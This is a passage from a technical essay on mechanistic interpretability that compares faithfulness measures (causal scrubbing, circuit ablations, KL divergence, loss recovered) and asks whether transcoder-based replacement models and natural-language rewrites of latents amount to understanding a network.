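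The six-weight network for finding the larger of two numbers, which outputs ReLU(a) + ReLU(b − a), shows how this works. Suppose someone claims that the second neuron represents the amount by which b exceeds a. For a = 2 and b = 5, replacing the neuron's activation with its activation on any other input with the same difference should then leave the output unchanged. On a = 10 and b = 13, for example, the activation is also 3, so the output remains 5. Now suppose someone claims that the neuron depends only on b. Then using its activation from a = 4 and b = 5 should also leave the output unchanged, but that activation is 1, and the output drops to 3.

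An ordinary ablation wouldn't distinguish these two claims, because both imply that the neuron matters. Causal scrubbing tests what information the important parts carry, as well as whether the supposedly unimportant parts can be removed. It replaces the activations of the unimportant parts with activations from unrelated inputs, which keeps them within their normal range. It is therefore a better test of whether the mechanisms match than a score that only covers the final output.

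The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* uses "percentage of loss recovered" to measure how good an explanation is, but the percentage can mislead. One example was a small model that checks whether parentheses are balanced. An explanation of it recovered 72% of the loss and left a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, and a program that gave that probability every time, without reading the sequence, would have a loss of only 0.57. If the original model's loss was close to zero, the baseline loss must have been about 4.4. A baseline loss can be that high because a very confident model is penalized heavily when scrambled activations lead it to the wrong answer. The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful, since the scrubbed model was still very confident and each mistake therefore added heavily to its loss.

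The strictest version also takes a lot of compute, because it treats every path from input to output separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In a 12-layer transformer, a signal can pass through or skip each of 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks. That gives almost 17 million paths, even before counting the separate heads in each attention block. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) leaves this version out of its experiments and describes it as often intractable.

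### The choice of ablation changes the task

Miller and colleagues instead compared tests that need less computation, using circuits that other researchers had published. The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small and completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that help the model choose Mary over John. When they replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name.

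That percentage changed with seemingly unimportant details. Using activations from a different sentence instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating heads at every position instead of only the specified positions. Cutting individual connections between heads, instead of removing a head's whole output, raised the median score well above 100%. This worried Miller and colleagues because the original claim was about connections, which makes cutting them the more appropriate test.

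Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. Here is an invented case with two sentences, where each number is the preference for the right name:

| | Original model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Sentence 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% |
| Average | 2.05 | 1.5 | 525% |

Dividing the two average preferences gives 73%, while averaging the two percentages gives 525%. In the real data, a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual sentences.

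Some of this dependence on method is unavoidable. Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a written program, so the correct explanation is known exactly. One of these programs calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. In its transformer, one connection carries only the position of each character. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position, so the connection has to be part of the circuit. Replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, because the third character is third in every input, so the circuit doesn't need it. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to fail on such programs. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to search for the circuit and to define the correct answer, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

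Anyone writing a network by hand has to supply the position information, whichever ablation is used. An ablation that leaves constant information in place supplies it to the circuit being tested. The same is true of whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name at the end of the sentence. An average taken over similar sentences preserves the tendency to predict a name, so a circuit can score well without any mechanism to produce it.

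### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

High average scores can also hide a failure to reproduce the model's errors. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 test sentences. A circuit that always chose the right one would agree with it 99.1% of the time without reproducing a single mistake. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore measured agreement separately on the sentences that the model gets right and those it gets wrong. These are their results for the 26-head circuit, with a task score of 1 meaning that the circuit prefers the right name as strongly as the model does on average:

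| Replacement for the other heads | Task score | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Output on another sentence | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants fitted to match the model | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's mistakes. The circuit reproduces far fewer because, like ARC's 22-neuron network, it usually gives the right answer where the original model is wrong. The replacement that made the circuit reproduce the most mistakes also made it disagree with the model more often when the model was right.

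Zhang and colleagues tested whether the mistakes were just close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. They paired each mistake with a correct answer on which the model had been equally undecided. With average outputs, the circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of those correct answers but only 14.8% of the mistakes. Close calls explained more on multiple-choice science questions, where some of the gaps between correct answers and mistakes shrank or disappeared. Most of the circuits they tested reproduced correct answers better than mistakes, but on a task about Python documentation, one automatically extracted circuit reproduced 69.4% of the mistakes and 65.6% of the correct answers.

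They then tried to fix this with ACDC, an automatic method that removes connections one at a time as long as the model's output changes very little. On the sentences with two names, it produced a circuit that agreed with the model on 98.7% of correct answers but only 9.3% of mistakes. ACDC was set up to match the model's predictions rather than the right answers, but mistakes made up only about 1% of its examples. Giving mistakes half the weight raised agreement on them to 37.0% and lowered agreement on correct answers to 91.0%. Per 1,000 ordinary sentences, the circuit would then agree with the model on about two or three more mistakes and about 76 fewer correct answers. Searching with 500 mistakes and 500 correct answers gave 44.2% agreement on mistakes and 91.4% on correct answers.

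Adding the missing parts worked better. Starting from the 26-head circuit, Zhang and colleagues searched for other heads to restore at particular positions and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new sentences, the share of mistakes reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of mistakes. On another fresh sample, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point they had been willing to accept.

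This also lengthened the explanation from the 26 entries in the original circuit to 89. Some of the additions have no obvious place in a rule for picking a name. In one sentence ending with "Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly answers Courtney instead of Sara. Replacing the information from the object word with that from "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. The object apparently affects which name the later heads suppress. Someone who wrote a network from the 26-head explanation would have left this effect out and, judging by the average score, would have had little reason to look for it.

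### Variance, divergence and loss

Loss is one of three measures that people often confuse. Variance explained compares activations inside the network. If h is a layer's list of activations and ĥ is the reconstruction, it is:

- variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (variance of h)

This treats a direction as important if the activations vary a lot along it, whether or not later layers use it. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that used 593 latents for the direction with the most variance, although changing that direction had almost no effect after the first position in the text. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output used two. In another experiment, researchers isolated a component that typically contained only 6 to 7% of a concept's variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put the second concept among the model's top five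 answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5%.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares predictions. If the original gives each possible next word a probability p and the rewriting gives it q, the divergence is:

- KL = sum over all words of p · log(p/q)

It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Loss depends only on the probability of the word that actually came next. Suppose that word is "cat":

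| | "cat" | "dog" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rewriting | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The original and the rewriting both have a loss of 0.69, so the rewriting looks perfect, but the KL divergence is 0.42 because the rewriting has swapped the probabilities of "dog" and "car". Errors on different words can also cancel. If the original gives two right words a probability of 0.5 each, and a rewriting gives them 0.25 and 1, the average loss is the same. KL divergences on different words can't cancel like this, because they are never negative.

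A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggested comparing output distributions for this reason. The reply was that researchers sometimes want to explain only an average, such as how well a model does overall, and a test shouldn't require them to explain more than that. That is reasonable for a claim about an average. The hand-writing test makes a broader claim, so it requires more from each measure:

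| Measure | What a hand-written copy would have to show |
|---|---|
| Variance explained | No error along any direction that later layers use |
| KL divergence | Almost none on any kind of input, including rare ones |
| Loss | The same loss as the original on each input, not only on average |

Of the three, only a KL divergence near zero on every input would establish a behavioural match. To establish a mechanism match, it would also have to stay near zero when someone makes corresponding changes inside both networks. None of these measures shows where a copy came from. A duplicate of the original weights gets a perfect result on all three, even if nobody understands how the network works. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one latent at a time, without having any interesting structure.

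### Why researchers still use the score

Researchers can calculate loss recovered with little compute, using a few hundred passages of text and no labels or list of correct features. Shi and colleagues report that a more varied set of eight tests takes nearly two hours for one autoencoder on a single graphics card, and that some of those tests give noticeably different results when repeated on the same autoencoder.

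The problem with baselines also disappears when researchers compare two rewritings of the same part of the same model, because the original and ablated losses are then fixed. The rewriting with the lower loss gets the higher score whichever ablation they choose. Reporting the raw increase in loss next to the percentage would also let readers compare the result with other work. A rewriting with a low score makes the model much worse, so it has certainly left out something that matters.

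Squared error, KL divergence and the increase in loss often improve together. All three fell along smooth curves when Gao and colleagues made their autoencoders larger while keeping the number of active latents fixed. That makes loss a useful guide to progress within one method, though the pattern did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training.

The score is less reliable as a measure of how much anyone has understood, since a copy can do fairly well on average without the many rare mechanisms. Training can also raise the score directly. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) added a short final stage in which the autoencoder also learned to match the model's predictions, which removed 20 to 50% of the remaining increase in loss. In the invented example at the start, a 50% reduction would raise the score from 95% to 97.5% with one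 baseline, and from 66% to 83% with the other. But Karvonen found that some results improved and others got worse on tests of how well the latents correspond to known concepts.

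## Do transcoders and replacement models count as a scaled-up version of the test?

A transcoder is a network trained to compute an MLP layer's output from its input, using a very large number of latents, of which only a few are active at a time. It can therefore take over the layer's calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes what a layer contains and leaves the calculation to the original weights. Researchers have trained transcoders for every MLP layer of several language models and run them in place of the original layers, producing what is called a replacement model. Anthropic has built one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model far larger than any network people have written by hand.

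### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, studied a design with two steps:

- z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)
- output = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP layer and z lists the activations of the latents. Each latent has an encoder vector, one row of W_enc, which determines how strongly an input activates it. It also has a decoder vector, one column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the output. An ordinary MLP has the same form. A transcoder is much wider, and its training penalizes activity:

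- training loss = squared distance between the two outputs + λ · sum of the activations

A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but usually makes the copy less accurate.

This design makes the connections between layers easy to calculate. A latent t in a later layer reads the residual stream, which includes whatever an earlier latent s has added to it. At the same position in the text, s contributes this much to the total inside t's ReLU:

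- contribution = activation of s × (decoder vector of s · encoder vector of t)

Suppose s adds the direction (2, 1, 0) and t has the encoder vector (0.5, −0.5, 3). The weight from s to t is their dot product, 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which is the same for every input. When s has an activation of 4, it adds 2 to t's total, and when its activation is 10, it adds 5.

Latents from sparse autoencoders don't have fixed weights like this. Thousands of neurons that switch on and off with the input separate a latent before the MLP from a latent after it, so researchers have to measure the link again for each input. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one sentence. Measuring the link in that sentence doesn't show whether English surnames would activate the later latent too, but a fixed weight does. For one latent in GPT-2 small, they multiplied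 the encoder vector by the vector of every token in the vocabulary. Fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski" scored highest, so they could guess, without looking at any text, that the latent responds to Polish and similar surnames.

### Replacing every MLP layer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each latent write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and of every later layer. They call this a cross-layer transcoder. Its version of the third layer's output, for example, adds up contributions from latents in three layers:

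- output of layer 3 = W(1→3)·z₁ + W(2→3)·z₂ + W(3→3)·z₃

A cross-layer transcoder helps when several layers contribute to the same computation, because a single latent can supply every layer's part. Ameisen and colleagues often found that successive layers of a model strengthened the same signal. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's country to be filled in, ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in layer 1.

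The largest cross-layer transcoder trained on an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active on a typical token. When it replaced all the MLP layers, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher.

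To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make two further adjustments to build a local replacement model. First, they fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model, along with the normalization factors, which keep activations at a standard scale. Second, they add an error node at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the original MLP output and the transcoder's output there. The local replacement model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.

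Because the attention patterns are frozen, the remaining links between latents are simple multiplications like the one above, and researchers can draw them as a graph. When the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate latents for saying D, A and G in the right places, which then activate latents for saying "DAG". Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of links. Automatic pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and keeps about 80% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar latents by hand.

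The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt. The rest starts at error nodes, which have no explanation. In a comparison with 10 million latents each, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37. They were nearly equal on the completeness score, which gives partial credit for each step, at 0.80 and 0.78.

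Path length probably explains the difference in scores. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps keep about 60%. At 78% per step, 3.7 steps keep about 40%. These figures are close to the reported scores, although the path lengths come from a different comparison and the match may be partly luck. The cross-layer transcoder seems to keep about as much influence per step as the per-layer ones but takes fewer steps, which is an advantage only if the original model doesn't depend on the missing steps.

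### Five questions for a replacement model

The hand-writing test makes several demands at once, and a replacement model may meet only some of them. It helps to ask about them separately:

- Who chose the weights?
- Does the model run without the original?
- Is it simpler than what it replaces?
- Do its intermediate steps match the original's under intervention?
- Could someone rebuild each part from a statement of what it does?

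A replacement model breaks the test's ban on training because its transcoder's weights are learned. Ameisen and colleagues chose the number of latents and how strongly to penalize activity, then trained the transcoder for the research model on about 3 billion tokens. After training, people labelled the latents and grouped them.

Neither kind of replacement model runs without the original. The full version keeps the original's attention layers, so a large part of the network remains unexplained. The local version also takes its attention patterns and error nodes from a run of the original on the same prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes it as preserving the original MLP outputs. Its exact match with the original is no evidence of understanding, because a transcoder with every latent switched off would match just as well. The error nodes would supply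 the full MLP outputs.

Sometimes the error nodes supply almost everything. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a replacement model of Qwen-3 0.6B agrees with the original on the most likely token 98.7% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 50% for the research model, because Mao and colleagues study prompts in a fixed format, which narrows down the next token, while Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easy cases. Any such figure also depends on how many layers the transcoders replace at once and whether error nodes correct the transcoders' outputs.

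High agreement also didn't guarantee a usable explanation. Mao and colleagues looked for the latents behind three operations of a memory system: extracting a fact from a conversation, deciding what to do with it, and answering from it later. For the decision, removing the ten most important latents changed the probability of the model's answer by 0.26 more than removing random ones did. For the other two, the difference was at most about 0.01 and indistinguishable from zero.

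Whether a replacement model is simpler depends on whether one counts the latents active on a token or all of the transcoder's parameters. Fewer than one in 100,000 of the research model's latents are active on a single token, which makes that token much easier to study. But the complete transcoder is enormous. Ameisen and colleagues' estimate of the compute needed to train a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B implies about 63 billion parameters, assuming the usual six operations per parameter for each training token. That is more than 20 times as many as Gemma 2 2B itself has.

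### Do the intermediate steps match?

The evidence is encouraging for short chains of steps. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of latents works on the final digits, and another estimates the size of the answer. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the final-digit route weakened but the size estimate stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

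In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found a longer chain in Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the word "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, latents for "accountant" were already active when it made that choice. Setting such latents to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five often corrected the model when it had failed to say "an", while multiplying random latents did not help. The effect became much weaker when they held all the other latents fixed, so much of the effect passes through intermediate latents for saying "a" or "an".

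Indirect effects like this matter most. When the attention patterns are frozen, a direct link between two latents is almost certain to pass an intervention test, because the test only repeats the multiplication that produced the link. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the real test is whether the effects continue correctly through later steps. They often had to push latents to negative values to see a clear effect, and they chose the range of layers where the effect was largest.

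A more general test was less favourable. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside the research model and its local replacement, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The squared error in the effects was about 40% of their size, and it grew quickly over further layers. Larger transcoders matched the original model's outputs better but its mechanism less well, doing slightly worse on the direction of the effects and much worse on their size.

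Error nodes contribute to this problem because they don't respond to interventions. Suppose an MLP gives 10 along some direction and the transcoder gives 8, so the error node adds 2. After a researcher changes an earlier latent, the MLP would give 5 and the transcoder gives 4. The error node still adds 2, so the local replacement gives 6 instead of 5. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization factors also distort the size of the effects.

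### How a good copy can use the wrong mechanism

Transcoders have to match the original model after every layer, which leaves little room for a different method, so there is reason to expect them to copy its mechanism fairly closely. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) makes this argument and then gives a counterexample, though Olah calls the note preliminary.

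The original network in this example calculates the absolute value of each number in a list separately:

- y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learns these two parts for each number. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a latent that recognises this list and outputs it whole, a mechanism the original doesn't have. Training produced the extra latent because using one active latent for the repeated list is sparser than using three.

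A simplified version of that latent shows why it matters. Suppose its activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and it adds the same amount to the first three outputs:

| First three inputs | Original | Memorising latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The original and the copy agree on the repeated list, but changing the first input affects only one output in the original and three in the copy. Olah removed the memorising latent by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Some other latents remained slightly off. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition adds small accidental effects that a clean explanation should leave out.

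Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by bypassing an intermediate step. Suppose the original model recognises "Copenhagen" in layer 1 and uses that result to retrieve "Denmark" in layer 2. One cross-layer latent can read the word in layer 1, write the first result there, and write "Denmark" directly into layer 2. This reproduces both layers' outputs with one active latent instead of two. But if someone erases the first result, the original model no longer retrieves "Denmark", while the transcoder still outputs it.

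*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model that computes with true-or-false values. The transcoder replaced multi-step calculations with sums of single steps and still matched the model's behaviour. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this replacement. The researchers' online summary adds preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour. Some of the advantage in replacement score, 0.61 against 0.37, may therefore come from skipping steps that the original model takes.

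### How many latents are copies of neurons?

Researchers turned to transcoders because so many neurons are polysemantic. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and reported that many latents are close copies of single neurons anyway. A latent counted as a copy if its encoder and decoder directions were both close to those of the same neuron.

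Copies were rare in early layers and common in late ones. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, they made up 6% to 37% of latents but 58% to 83% of the activity, because they were active much more often than other latents. In a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of such latents cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and checked which latents appeared in both. These are results for one late layer of Gemma 3 4B:

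| Latents in each transcoder | Latents found in both | Of these, copies of neurons | Share of activity from latents found in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

With a million latents, about 86% of the activity came from latents that had no close match in the second run. A person who wrote those latents by hand would be copying the results of one training run, which may have little to do with the original network. In one of the two training setups, many of these latents had also stayed close to their random starting directions.

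The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that only the copies correspond stably to something in the MLP. The table doesn't fully support that, since 7,800 of the 20,400 latents found in both 256,000-latent transcoders were not copies of neurons. A strict matching threshold could also miss latents that reappear in a slightly different direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study such near matches.

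Their comparison of Jacobians supports the same view of the mechanism. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3 against the MLP. The latents that copy neurons scored about 0.3 on their own, and the remaining latents scored about 0.05. The latents that best match the mechanism are therefore the copies of neurons, which a transcoder was least needed to find.

This suggests a simpler replacement that keeps only the few dozen most active neurons in a layer. It worked badly until Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one table of weights to correct the pruned layer's output. With that correction, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's than they did with a transcoder, but the layer's output was reconstructed much less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct apparently doesn't affect the model's predictions.

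The comparison slightly favours the neurons because their correction was trained to lower the KL divergence, while transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct activations. A short final round of training on predictions improves sparse autoencoders, so it might also close some of the gap for transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders on every measure, but tested the neurons without a trained correction.

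Transcoder latents detect specific combinations of words much better than neurons do. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent that best detected the phrase, then looked at the text that activated it most strongly. That text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Neurons also became harder to interpret than latents when the researchers included weaker activations. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, and the transcoder combined neurons into latents that responded only to red. It is still unclear whether the original model uses "red" as a unit or only contains the information needed to build one.

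### Could someone rebuild each part?

Addition is the most promising case, because researchers can test a latent on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The resulting grid describes exactly what the latent does on those sums. It also led to an explanation of why the model needs intermediate steps. Before the ReLU, a latent that reads two numbers separately adds one amount for each number, so its totals obey:

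- total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

A latent for "the sum is 5" would need positive totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made from the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the latent would be active for that sum too. The model instead uses latents that act as entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Someone writing a reimplementation by hand could use that explanation directly.

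Labels are less reliable elsewhere. Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some latents when they relied on examples of text. They took the latent for 6 plus 9 to be one for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed. Another latent, which they grouped with those for Michael Jordan, responded more strongly to the word "synergy". They also wrote twelve prompts that all led Haiku to output "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. A hand-written version with a single "say during" latent would therefore have a part that the replacement model lacks.

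The fixed weights don't provide a complete wiring diagram either. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so there is some weight between almost any two of them, even if they are never active together. Many of the strongest weights into one latent for names of games came from unrelated latents. Ameisen and colleagues got a more sensible list by accounting for how often two latents were active together. This correction can miss inhibition, because a latent that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active alongside it. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread measured how individual weights affect the training loss and found both helpful and harmful weights at every size. Someone writing a reimplementation by hand therefore can't choose which weights to keep by size alone.

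Replacement models don't explain how the original model chooses where to attend, because they copy those choices from it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as (B). Their graph showed that the model answered "B" by copying the letter from the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the choice of where to attend. A hand-written reimplementation would have to compute that choice itself.

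### Does a trained replacement pass?

Supporters of counting replacement models can argue that people who write networks by hand rely on training too. ARC found its rules by studying trained weights, and the table of connections in the 50-neuron network with shared codewords came from a trained network. On this view, it doesn't matter how the parts are found, as long as a person can state them afterwards. Replacement models also cover whole language models, and they have led to correct predictions about interventions. For the addition latents, a person could probably write many of the weights from the grids.

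The argument against counting replacement models is that they are trained, not written from someone's interpretation, so they work equally well without any labels. When Ameisen and colleagues misinterpreted the latent for 6 plus 9, their mistake had no effect on the model's output, whereas a similar mistake in the hand-written curve circuit would have produced a faulty curve detector. Shi and colleagues likewise treat successful substitution and causal explanation as different levels of evidence.

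The argument against counting them seems stronger, so a trained replacement model doesn't pass the test, however well it matches the original. Ameisen and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say their goal is a set of interpretable parts with interpretable connections that hold on every input, and that graphs of single prompts fall short of it. A replacement model's latents are better understood as candidates for the parts of a hand-written copy. Testing a latent would mean discarding its trained weights, writing a replacement from its label alone, and checking whether the model still works.

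## What happens when the parts are rewritten from their written explanations?

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) discarded the trained weights that determine when each latent is active and had a language model predict the activations from one-sentence explanations. Wrong explanations can therefore affect the layer's output, unlike in a replacement model. The transformer performed about as well with the rewritten layer as it did with the layer removed.

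### Predicting a neuron from a sentence

The idea goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues gave GPT-4 texts that strongly activated one neuron of GPT-2 XL and asked it for a short explanation of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received only that explanation and a new text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. In simulation scoring, an explanation scores well if these predictions resemble the true activations.

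Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a stricter version that puts the predicted activations back into the model:

- ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that is no better than a constant scores 0. The test is close to reimplementing a single neuron by hand, except that a language model takes the person's place. It takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between predicted and true activations instead.

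A little over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

Correlation can also make a broad explanation look better than it is. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" occurs ten times in 1,000 words, six of them after one of those words. The explanation "the word stop" then produces six true positives and four false positives, but the correlation is still 0.77.

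Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI first tried to simulate a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. It had 131,000 latents, of which about 50 were active on any token. Using the explanations, Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified 42% of the active latents and about 90% of the inactive ones, which left about 13,000 inactive latents wrongly predicted to be active on each token. Even when they counted only predictions made with more than 99.9% confidence, about 170 latents remained, and almost never was one of them active. When Llama rated only active latents, its predictions of how strongly they were active had a correlation of between 0.1 and 0.2 with the true values.

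### One layer of Pythia

For the full experiment, Paulo and Belrose used a smaller model, Pythia 160M, and trained a transcoder on its sixth MLP layer. The transcoder has 32,768 latents and keeps only the 32 most active ones on each token. They rewrote it in four steps:

1. A language model looks at passages in which a latent is active and writes a one-sentence explanation.
2. Llama 3 8B receives the explanation and a new passage, and rates from 0 to 9 how well the last token fits. The prediction is the average rating, weighted by the probability Llama gives to each number.
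3. A correction rescales the predictions for each latent.
4. The 32 largest predictions stay, and the transcoder's trained decoder vectors turn them into the layer's output.

The explanations therefore replace only the encoder. The decoder vectors and a skip connection that carries the layer's input directly to its output keep their trained weights. Even so, testing 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions, each by a model 50 times as large as Pythia 160M.

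The correction in step 3, called quantile normalization, was necessary because Llama predicted high activations far too often. It keeps the order of a latent's predictions but replaces their values with values the latent actually takes. Suppose the latent's true activations on five tokens are four zeros and a 6, and the simulator predicts 4, 3, 7, 2 and 5. The 7 becomes a 6 and the rest become 0. If the 7 was on the wrong token, the latent is now active on that token and inactive on the right one.

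Paulo and Belrose compared the resulting losses with those of Pythia at earlier stages of its training:

| Version of the layer | Same loss as Pythia trained on |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its own encoder | about 25% of the data |
| Every latent simulated | 10–15% of the data |
| Output set to zero | about the same |
| Every latent simulated, no rescaling | almost no data |

These equivalents are rough because Pythia's loss on the test passages didn't fall steadily during training. The rewritten layer would score close to 0% on the loss recovered scale, with a zero output as the baseline. Replacing only the best-explained latents was slightly better than setting them to zero, while replacing randomly chosen ones was worse. A sparse autoencoder at the same layer gave similar results.

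One variant clearly beat the zero output. The rescaling values normally came from a separate sample of 10 million tokens, but the loss improved significantly when Paulo and Belrose took them from the test passages instead. The average latent is active on about one token in 1,000, so on only about ten of the 10,000 passages, and a small mismatch between samples can matter a lot. They expect that calibrating on 100,000 passages would also beat the zero output, but lacked the resources to check. The better result depends on knowing how often and how strongly each latent is active on the test passages themselves, which nobody would know for new text.

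The explanations may still contain information even if the simulated output only ties with outputting zero. When the correct and simulated outputs are vectors of equal length, the squared error is twice that of outputting zero if they are unrelated, and equal to it if their cosine similarity is 0.5. A simulation that ties therefore points partly in the right direction, and halving its output would cut the error to 75% of that from outputting zero. Loss doesn't follow squared error exactly, but a rewriting that scaled down its uncertain predictions might have done better.

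### How specific would the explanations have to be?

Paulo and Belrose mainly blame low specificity, which is the share of inactive latents that the simulator correctly marks as inactive. On each token, 32 latents should be active and 32,736 should not:

- false alarms = (1 − specificity) × 32,736

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of marked latents that are right, if all 32 are found |
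|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

They measured a specificity of about 80%. The simulator would need 99.9% to get as many correct latents as false alarms, and 99.99% for nine out of ten latents it marks as active to be correct. These figures assume that it finds every active latent. If it found only 42% of them, as with Gemma, it would need about 99.96% to get as many correct latents as false alarms.

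Keeping only the 32 highest predictions limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that they are the right ones. At 99% specificity, the simulator marks 359 latents, including the 32 right ones. If it can't rank those 359, choosing 32 at random gives about three that are right.

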